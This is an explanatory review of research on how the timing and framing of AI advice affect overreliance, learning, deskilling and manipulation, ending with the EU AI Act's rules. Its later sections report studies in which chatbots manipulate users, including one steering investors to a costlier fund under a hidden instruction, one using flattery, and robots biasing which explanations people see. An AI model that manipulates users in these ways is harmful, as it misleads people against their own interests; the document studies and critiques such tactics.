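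Researchers can also measure effort by giving people a second task, which they react to more slowly when their main task is demanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) used this method with people who read computer code, with or without AI, and then took a quiz. Those who had used AI showed a higher mental workload during the quiz, when they no longer had it. Measuring effort only while people used the AI would have missed this. Ghosh and colleagues used a questionnaire and found no significant difference in reported mental load between the versions of their review step, which could mean that the extra questions took little effort or that people couldn't report it accurately.

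A design can also change what people do without making them more aware of a problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or promoting a brand. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment the tactic appeared reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other results. Even with warnings, people rarely flagged the manipulation themselves, and they reported no more awareness of it afterwards. With about 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that writing a response was useless, but it doesn't support the idea that more reflection protects people better.

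### Is checking worth the effort?

Another explanation for overreliance is that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they would gain by checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and tests it in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

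Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking would catch every error. Checking is then worth an average of 2 cents per maze. It makes sense to trust the AI if solving a large maze feels like 5 cents' worth of effort, but to check its answer if following a highlighted route feels like only 1 cent's worth. Raising the reward to 30 cents would make checking worth 6 cents, enough to justify solving the maze without the route.

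The results mostly fit this account. People who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it more as the mazes got harder. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but not on the small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction on the medium ones too. Overreliance was lower when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to use or helped with harder mazes. In three other experiments, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when questions were difficult. This fits the same pattern, but people may also have realised that their own answers were less reliable.

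The psychologist Falk Lieder and colleagues explain anchoring in a similar way. In their "resource-rational" account, people adjusting away from an anchor stop when another step no longer seems worth the effort, rather than at the first plausible answer. Suppose someone starts 50 points from the estimate they would reach with unlimited thought, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first step gains 10 points, the second 8, and the fifth only about 4. If a step is worth taking only when it gains at least 5 points, they stop after four, still about 20 points off. If the stakes were twice as high, a gain of 2.5 points would be enough, and they would stop about 10 points off. The remaining bias comes from a reasonable use of limited effort, so telling people about anchoring might reduce it less than making each step easier.

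Vasconcelos and colleagues reinterpret cognitive forcing functions as changes to how much effort thinking takes. Their account is hard to refute because almost any effect of a design could count as a change in effort or benefit. It is also compatible with two kinds of thinking, since whether someone deliberates could depend on a comparison of effort and benefit.

The explanations do make different predictions about a bare delay, one that gives people more time but no new way to check. For people working on a large maze with the AI's answer in front of them, they predict roughly the following:

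| Change | If people are too hasty | If checking takes too much effort |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-second wait, with no route shown | They catch more errors | Little changes |
| The route shown, with no wait | Little changes | They catch more errors |

Vasconcelos and colleagues' results on the largest mazes support the prediction about effort in the second row. The residents in Norman and colleagues' study took longer over their diagnoses without becoming more accurate, which also suggests that time alone may not be enough. However, Rastogi and colleagues' participants rejected more of the deliberately reversed predictions when they had more time per case.

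Neither prediction is as clear-cut as the table suggests. A compulsory wait might help even on the effort account, because people can no longer save time by skipping the check. That could explain Rastogi and colleagues' result, since their participants couldn't move on early. An easy explanation might also help without any slow thinking, because a hasty person might notice at a glance that a highlighted route goes through a wall. An experiment that varied both the wait and the route, and measured mental load, could help separate these possibilities.

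### What designers can still use

Designers can choose when to show advice without settling the debate over dual-process theory. They can use FASCAI's three ways of timing a recommendation, for example, whether or not these correspond to System 1, System 2 and metacognition. But designers have to measure overreliance and underreliance with each one, rather than infer them from its name.

The theory is still useful for generating ideas. For example, designers can look for cases where a tempting answer comes to mind quickly and a better one is within reach. Using the effort account, they can ask what a person would have to do to find the AI's mistake. If the person would have to redo the whole task, a clearer explanation or a link to the relevant evidence may help more than a delay. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* similarly proposes reducing the effort of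 mechanical searching when people check sources, so that they can put more effort into judging the evidence.

Designers should be even more careful about applying the labels to the AI itself. Bonnefon and Rahwan warn that trying to imitate fast and slow thinking in machines affects how people relate to those machines. The analogy can inspire engineers, but it can also mislead them, as well as regulators and users. Someone who sees a chatbot "thinking" for a long time may assume it has doubted and double-checked its answer as a careful person would, which could make them less likely to check the answer themselves.

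## Do people learn from being slowed down, and does everyone benefit?

Slowing people down doesn't teach them much by itself. In the experiments so far, people learned more when they had to work out an answer from information the AI gave them, or when they tried a problem and then saw the right answer. This matters because designers often defend slower designs as a way to keep or build skill, and FASCAI's designers prefer System 2 and metacognitive nudges partly for that reason. To test the claim, researchers have to take the AI away and see how people do.

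### Explanations without an answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with help, and the third without help.

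The learning score is the share of the possible improvement between the first question and the third. Someone who goes from 50% correct to 75% scores 0.5, and someone who drops from 50% to 25% scores −0.5. Each of the three experiments compared one AI design with two kinds of feedback that involved no AI:

| AI design | Improvement with the AI's help | Learning from the AI design | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when also given the explanation |
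|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation shown at once | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Answer first, then see both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs improved decisions while people had the AI's help, but only giving an explanation without a recommendation helped people learn significantly more than telling them whether they were right. A replication gave the same result. Answering first, which is FASCAI's System 2 nudge, did not help people learn more.

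Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who see a recommendation can accept or reject it without working through the explanation. People who see only an explanation, such as that avocados are fatty, still have to work out which meal it favours. That step is small, and many real decisions don't depend on a single fact that an explanation can supply. The AI was always right, and the scores measure what people remembered minutes later, since the median session took six minutes. No experiment directly compared the AI designs. Their layouts also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third design and to the recommended answer in the others.

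### Alerts and answers in chess

Poulidis and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of help on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the software revealed the best move at certain critical moments in some games. In others, it only told players that the moment was important, and in the rest it gave no help.

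Both kinds of help were better than none. Revealing the move improved the immediate move the most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on the moves after it.

The researchers think being given a move interrupted players' own thinking, and one player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." But the best move can also put players in a position they wouldn't have chosen and don't know how to play. If that caused some of the later mistakes, explaining the plan behind the move might help as much as withholding the move.

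A few weak moves in the same game don't show that a player has lost skill. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, by Poulidis and two colleagues, reports a more direct test of skill, a 12-week trial with more than 200 chess-club students. Everyone used an app that alerted them to critical positions. After they moved, it showed whether they had found the best move and, if not, revealed and explained it. A randomly chosen group could also press a button to reveal the best move whenever they wanted.

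Students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while students without the button improved by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The difference remained in tests weeks after the training ended. Students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from less practice. The harm came mostly from requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. That finding is less certain than the overall comparison because students chose when to press the button.

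Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups, even the one with the weaker result, improved more than students who had not taken part, although the volunteers may have been keener to begin with.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* suggests, among other remedies, a 30-second wait before a hint and a limit on the number of requests. The trial tested neither, since it only compared people with and without the help button. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer by varying the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. Between the first phase and a final phase without AI, the average reward rose by 1.95 for people who had no AI, 1.66 for those with high-cost help and 1.32 for those with low-cost help. This order is consistent with obstacles protecting learning, but the evidence was weak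 even for the largest gap (one-sided *p* < 0.10).

Like Gajos and Mamykina's answer-first group, the chess students without the button had to answer before seeing the software's answer, but unlike that group, they learned. One likely reason is that the chess app told them what the right move had been, while the meal software gave advice that participants knew might be wrong and that nobody confirmed. When Gajos and Mamykina's participants were told the right answer and the reason for it, they learned about as much as from the explanation alone.

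### Doctors' skill after routine AI use

For professionals, the concern is usually deskilling, the loss of a skill they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied it at four Polish centres that introduced software for marking possible polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

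Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something other than AI could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

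The patients also changed, but the rise in the share of men from 38% to 45% should have increased detection, since men are more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that detection fell most at centres that had started with the highest rates. This is a stronger reason to doubt that deskilling caused the fall. Deskilling could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

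Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less effort scanning for polyps, because the software does it, and more on exposing hidden areas or judging what they find. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals make sure doctors can still work unaided, for example by scheduling periods with the AI switched off. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that forcing functions or nudges might help restore critical thinking.

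A newer study from Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The figures are the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
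| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better with AI, but almost none of that gain remained after they stopped using it, once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, so a lasting loss as large as the 31% fall in odds in Poland is unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths.

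Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Neither study varied when the software showed its marks, so there is no evidence yet that showing them later would protect a doctor's skill.

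### Knowing when to ask

On-demand advice works well only if people know when they need it, which is difficult because most people overestimate themselves. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and someone asks for its advice whenever they think they are less than 80% likely to be right. If their confidence is 15 points too high, they won't ask for advice when their real chance of being right is between 65% and 80%.

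In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano looked for people whose confidence matched their accuracy. They had 128 people make 20 predictions about other people's incomes and say how sure they were. The researchers used the same data to choose a cut-off for the gap between confidence and accuracy. By that cut-off, 116 participants were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident. On these figures, few people would qualify for FASCAI's metacognitive nudge.

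In a second study, with 159 people, Cau and Spano tried training participants by telling them how well calibrated they were, but this alone didn't improve their accuracy or calibration on later decisions without AI. Afterward, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice became better calibrated than people without AI. But they did this largely by adopting the AI's answers and confidence, so their better calibration doesn't show that they learned to judge their own accuracy.

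People also ask for help at unhelpful moments. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that they were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures was associated with better play later, while feedback on successes was associated with worse play.

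People may overuse help even when they know it hurts their learning. The students with the move-reveal button understood this, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. When Poulidis and colleagues asked what they would want in future training, the most popular choice, picked by 40%, was no tips at all. Research on education distinguishes asking for just enough help to continue from asking for the finished answer, which was the only help the button gave. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes that asking for the finished answer is associated with poorer learning.

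### Novices, experts and people who enjoy thinking

An alert helps only someone who can work out what to do about it. Alerts gave expert chess players more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players gained less from them. Skill also affects when help is useful. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes chess software that chooses when to intervene. For weaker players, it often intervened when the opponent's king was exposed, perhaps because stronger players already know how to finish such an attack.

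However, strong and weak players both overused the move-reveal button. Having the button reduced learning less for students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but even they learned more without it.

Gajos and Mamykina found that people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than people low in it (0.39 compared with 0.26). This fits Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 warning about widening the gap between the two groups. In their 2024 experiments, however, explanations alone also seemed to help people low in the trait.

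People who enjoy thinking are also not necessarily better at judging evidence. In Cau and Spano's second study, such people (those high in "need for cognition") rated their own abilities more highly but were no more accurate. People high in actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence against their own view and consider other people's opinions, were more accurate and rejected good advice less often.

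### Should a system adapt to how someone thinks?

If people benefit from different designs, a system could measure each person's traits and choose a design for them. Some evidence suggests that adapting to personality can help. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with AI agents that had different "personalities" to write advertisements, and concluded that suitable pairings worked better. But the experiment measured the quality of the ads and the teamwork, not whether people learned or caught errors. Cau and Spano found that assistance tailored to people's confidence improved accuracy over having no AI but, unlike the fixed answer-first design, didn't significantly improve calibration.

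Trait scores also predict little about an individual. By an estimate based on Gajos and Mamykina's published statistics, a random person from the high need-for-cognition group would have learned more than a random person from the low group only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The groups came from a four-item questionnaire, with each item scored from 1 to 5. People averaging 3.25 or less counted as low, so raising one answer by a single point could move someone into the high group.

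A wrong classification could do lasting harm. If a system gives ready-made answers to people it classifies as reluctant thinkers, they get less practice, and after a year their work may seem to confirm the label. People who fill in the questionnaire in a second language or in a hurry might be more likely to be misclassified.

A score for how someone thinks can be used for more than deciding when to give advice. An employer that collects it to choose between an alert and a recommendation could also consult it when deciding whom to promote. Records of how often each employee accepted bad advice could be misused in the same way, even if no one fills out a questionnaire.

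Systems can adapt to people without profiling their personalities. They could use recent behaviour on the task, such as the early overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, and delete the record when the session ends. Designers should also check whether one design would work for everyone. With explanations alone, even the people low in need for cognition averaged a learning score of 0.26, compared with 0.14 for participants in the original experiment who were told only whether they were right.

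## When is steering how someone thinks manipulation, and when is it illegal?

Designers can steer people's thinking openly and for the user's benefit, or secretly and for the designer's. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, but three of the main tests are whether the influence is hard to resist, whether it is hidden, and whether it gives people reasons. A design that encourages either fast or slow thinking can fail all three. The law is narrower than these tests. The EU bans manipulative AI only when it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, although consumer and financial rules cover some milder cases.

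### The objection to nudging fast thinking

Suppose a loan officer approves an application after seeing an AI's recommendation. If the officer treated the recommendation as evidence and found it convincing, their own judgement led to the decision. If they anchored on the first answer they saw, the designer got the result without persuading them, and a bad recommendation would have worked just as well. Critics of nudging object to this second kind of influence because it bypasses reasoning.

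FASCAI's System 1 nudge is open to this objection because it is supposed to work through anchoring. Ganapini and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that people become more passive under such nudges, which are seen as "scarcely conducive to fully autonomous human choices". They respond that people can always opt out and decide for themselves, citing the philosopher Yashar Saghai in support.

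### Is the influence easy to resist?

In *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013), Saghai argued that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it keeps every option available and is easy to resist. People must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, and their circumstances must let them do both without much effort.

The defence of FASCAI is incomplete by this standard. Ganapini and colleagues write that people can opt out of nudges fairly easily, but also that the System 1 nudge uses anchoring "to make it difficult for the human to deviate" from the recommendation. A loan officer may be allowed to reject the AI's answer but find it hard to do so.

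How hard a nudge is to resist probably depends on the situation, since immediate advice increased overreliance more under time pressure in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. A screen that passes Saghai's test on a quiet morning might fail it in a crowded emergency department. Ganapini and colleagues' planned test of agency looks for departures from the nudge, but it wouldn't measure how much effort they took.

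### Is it hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in 2019. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, such as biases or strong emotions. By this definition, even a weak influence can be manipulative if the person doesn't know about it.

An officer may see an immediate recommendation without knowing why it appeared immediately. Unlike the metacognitive nudge, FASCAI's System 1 nudge doesn't show the AI's confidence and track record. An officer who sees advice immediately on some applications and later on others might assume that the timing has no significance. If the designer chose the timing to make the officer anchor on the advice and didn't disclose this, the nudge would meet Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation.

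The designer could remove the secrecy with a short notice: "You are seeing this first because the AI has been right more often than you on similar applications. Seeing it first may sway you." The notice might not weaken the nudge much. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a form about end-of-life care had a preselected answer that could influence them, and the answer still affected their choices. Designers may therefore lose little by being open. But a nudge that works just as well after a warning may be hard to resist, so it could pass the test of openness and still fail Saghai's.

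### Does it give people reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) and a later paper, he argues that many automatic processes respond to evidence. For example, a default option can suggest that someone knowledgeable recommends it, and it is sensible to give that some weight. Levy thinks a well-designed nudge presents a reason in a form that people readily respond to.

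A recommendation from an accurate AI is also a reason to favor its answer, but it should get only limited weight. Rastogi and colleagues' formula can separate that weight from the excess. If an AI is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, its recommendation should multiply the odds of the recommended answer by 3. Someone who anchors on the recommendation with an exponent of 2 squares that factor and multiplies the odds by 9, as if the AI were right 90% of the time.

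Levy's argument supports the influence that the AI's accuracy justifies, whereas FASCAI's System 1 nudge relies on the extra pull from anchoring. That extra pull might help in one case, when people give AI advice too little weight and showing it early could bring them closer to the right amount. A designer who wanted to use this defence would have to measure how much weight each group of users already gives the advice.

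### Which nudges do people accept?

Ganapini and colleagues write that most people typically accept nudges of all kinds. Surveys broadly support this, but people's views vary with the kind of nudge and its purpose. Respondents to Sunstein's 2016 survey, for example, preferred System 2 nudges. In the same year, Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers reported that two representative US samples supported most nudges but viewed System 1 nudges less favourably and saw them as a greater threat to autonomy. The System 1 nudges included changing the order of options, which resembles changing when advice appears.

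Sunstein, Lucia Reisch and Julius Rauber surveyed people in eight countries for a 2018 paper. They found strong majority support for nudges in every country except Japan, with especially high approval in China and South Korea. Comparing these results with earlier surveys, they concluded that people in most liberal democracies approve of a nudge when it fits most citizens' interests and values and has no illicit purpose.

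These surveys were mostly about public policies with stated aims, such as reducing smoking. They provide little evidence of what people think about software that an employer uses to speed up its staff or a bank uses to sell funds. People's approval also depends on knowing a nudge's purpose, so their support for openly described nudges doesn't show that they would accept hidden ones.

### Slow nudges can manipulate too

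Software can steer people by asking a question such as "Are you sure?" only about choices its owner dislikes, even though the question seems respectful because it asks them to think again.

Suppose 1,000 people open savings accounts, and half choose a cheap fund and half an expensive one. Before they confirm, the app can ask "Are you sure?" and make them wait, and 20% of the people it asks switch to the other fund. If it asks everyone, 100 people move in each direction, so the split stays even. If it asks only those who chose the cheap fund, 400 end up with the cheap fund and 600 with the expensive one. Each customer sees a reasonable question, so only someone who compares what happened to both groups can see the bias.

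Companies have long used friction this way without AI. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon, which did not admit wrongdoing, had called its cancellation process "Iliad" internally. Each extra page gave customers another chance to reconsider cancelling, but joining did not involve a similar series of pages.

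Slowing people down for some choices but not others isn't always manipulative. It depends on why the designer did it and whether the people affected would accept that reason. A hospital might slow down readers of scans only when an AI reports no cancer, because mistakes there do the most harm. The hospital can explain this rule to patients and staff, and the rule will still work. A bank that questions customers only when their choices earn it less could hardly tell them so.

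### Hypernudges and the choice of values

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that software continually adjusts using data about each person and about people in general. A cafeteria shelf arranged to nudge customers looks the same to all of them, so anyone can inspect it and complain. A hypernudge differs from person to person and may change between visits, which makes it hard to notice or challenge.

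FASCAI has some of these features because it adapts to each person's record and could revise its rules over time. It is much more limited than the systems Yeung had in mind, since it uses only two inputs and its users know they are working with an AI. It would be more like those systems if it also profiled users' personalities and learned, for instance, who tends to give up when asked another question.

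Ganapini and colleagues treat values as settings that humans define for each situation. They compare this with governments that nudge citizens towards values society has agreed on, such as health. But a company that installs a controller can choose its values without society's agreement. If an insurer puts speed first, its claims handlers will get more System 1 nudges even if they want more time to think, and customers will bear the cost of any wrongly rejected claims. Ganapini and colleagues give no procedure for letting handlers or customers influence the settings. They do warn that nudges can do harm depending on their purpose and target, and they call for extreme care with groups such as children.

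### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how far a chatbot with a hidden instruction could steer people's choices. In the main experiment, 2,100 people first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

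One fund always paid more than the other, however the index performed, but which one depended on the amount invested. The payout is proportional to

(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

Someone investing 50 units ends up with 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 in fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 in fund B, so A is better. Someone investing all 100 units ends up with 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B, so B is better. B becomes the better fund above about 67 units.

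A random draw decided which fund the adviser would promote. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, received a hidden instruction, while human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

| Share choosing the better fund | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
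| Untrained human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by 23.6 points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. It was more persuasive than untrained advisers, whether steering investors toward the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors received their advice.

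When Greubel and colleagues gave the same model neutral instructions, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, so the chatbot didn't mislead people through a misunderstanding of the task. People's ability didn't protect them either. Those who had invested at least 67 units chose correctly 88% of the time without advice, but only about 48% of the time when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some may have relied on a simple rule, such as picking the lower percentage fee, that a confident argument could easily overturn.

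Telling people about a conflict of interest made no measurable difference. Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They did not know which choice would earn it, so they had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which recommendation to distrust. A more specific notice might work better, but Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots increased the selection of sponsored products, and explicitly labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

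The effect may not be the same size when more money is at stake. Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost an investor no more than about 9 pence on average, so people had little reason to check the advice. Most investors sent only a few messages, and many sent just one. This may have been partly cognitive surrender and partly a sensible decision not to spend several minutes on a few pence.

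The results also show why bypassing reasoning is too narrow a test of manipulation. The chatbots gave arguments, and about 91% of the conversations with them referred to the funds' fees. A person could think slowly about such an argument and still choose the worse fund because the chatbot had stressed the fee that favoured it. On Levy's account, this isn't a good nudge because the reasons are misleading. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the hidden instruction is the clearest problem. Investors were fairly satisfied with bad advice, rating the neutral chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

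### Choosing explanations for their effect

An AI can also steer people by choosing which true or plausible things to tell them. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes two systems that do this deliberately. One selects which explanations to show, and the other uses a small robot to emphasise some explanations by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes.

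In both systems, one model selects the decision the user ought to make. Another, trained on records of earlier users, predicts what the user will do after each possible presentation of the explanations. The system then picks the presentation that should bring the user's decision closest to the selected one.

Fukuchi and Yamada analysed data from 51 people who traded stocks for 45 simulated days with the robot. The AI's own choices would have earned 90,000 yen on a starting sum of 1 million. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how they traded:

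- 16 people followed the AI's choices closely and earned the most.
- 14 followed them but reacted too slowly when the AI's suggested holdings fell sharply, which cost them money.
- 10 traded little and often ignored the AI, but earned the second-highest profits.
- 11 tended to do the opposite of what the AI wanted in the first half, and did badly.

Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as evidence that the system respected freedom of choice. It shows that the robot didn't force anyone, but people who behave differently can still all be influenced without knowing it. The analysis compares the groups' choices with the AI's rather than with those of people who received unbiased explanations, so it can't show how much the emphasis influenced anyone. Fukuchi and Yamada also acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether users could avoid following a poor AI.

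Biased explanations are harder to defend than early recommendations. Users expect an explanation to help them judge the advice, but if the system chooses the explanation for its predicted effect, it also steers their judgment. The researchers suggest adjusting the strength of the nudge to each user, for example by weakening it for people who tend to resist. That might improve results but would also bring the system closer to a hypernudge.

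### Warning people about manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues used separate monitoring software to warn people at the moment a chatbot used a manipulative tactic. These warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the manipulative recommendations, but briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not.

Participants could also flag manipulative messages, but 80% never flagged any. Overall, participants flagged only 4% of messages containing flattery or excessive agreement, and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. They flagged 14% of messages in which the chatbot implied that it had human feelings or experiences, but still followed 73% of the accompanying recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe another experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering them but often chose the promoted product anyway.

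This is a problem for definitions based on secrecy, because a tactic that still works after people spot it may be just as harmful. Saghai's test covers such cases better because it depends on whether people can act on what they notice.

It also matters who runs the monitor, because a company that profits from a manipulative chatbot has little reason to warn its customers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a model with downloadable weights for their monitor, partly so that it could eventually run on the user's own device without sending private conversations to another company.

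### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to the risks it poses. Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative uses since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by a data-protection think tank, sets out the conditions as the European Commission interprets them. All of them must hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
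2. The system deploys techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
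5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission considers techniques purposefully manipulative if they are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum says these include techniques that exploit cognitive biases, even if the person is aware of the technique but can't resist it. A company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, unless the effect was incidental and the company took appropriate precautions.

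The table applies these conditions to a fast nudge and a slow one. In the fast nudge, a lender's AI shows its recommendation immediately so that loan officers will anchor on it. In the slow nudge, an investment app uses AI to decide when to ask "Are you sure?" and asks only customers who choose cheap funds.

| Condition | Loan recommendation shown first | "Are you sure?" for cheap funds only |
|---|---|---|
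| AI system in use | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited technique | Arguable, because the lender exploits a bias but the officer can see the advice | Likely, because the app disguises a sales tactic as a neutral check |
| Material distortion | Unlikely if officers have time to study each file, more plausible if they have seconds | Plausible if many customers switch funds because of the question |
| Significant harm | Possible for applicants who wrongly lose a loan | Depends on the amount and the time invested |
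| Causal link | Hard to show without comparing early and late advice | Easier to show from records of who saw the question and who switched |

The fast nudge would probably be legal in an ordinary lending office. The slow nudge is more likely to break the ban, but only if the harm is large enough. Suppose a customer invests €100,000 for 30 years at 5% a year before fees, and the question leads them to pick a fund that charges half a percentage point more. They would end up with about €375,000 instead of €432,000. On €100 invested for one year, the difference would be about 50 cents. The Commission also considers how many people a practice affects and how vulnerable they are, so many small losses might still count.

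Ordinary persuasion remains legal. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an AI system can appeal to emotions if it is transparent and provides accurate information. A chatbot also does not break the ban merely by making things up, as long as the company has warned users that it might.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, also covers general-purpose chatbots. If a chatbot is reasonably likely to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, its provider must take proportionate measures before release, such as safer design, user controls and limits on use. Businesses that deploy the chatbot must not bypass those safeguards.

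The guidelines aren't binding, and the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that they had announced no action under it by early 2026.

### The duty to address automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act deals more directly with the timing of advice. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of their own possible automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

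This duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to meet the new requirements only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

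Once the duty applies, a lender that deliberately used anchoring to get its loan officers to accept advice would have trouble explaining how its system kept them aware of automation bias. But Article 14 doesn't require officers to wait or to answer before seeing the advice. A provider might try to comply with training or an on-screen notice, although the experiments with warnings suggest that awareness alone may change little. Testing for overreliance under each design would give better evidence of whether oversight works.

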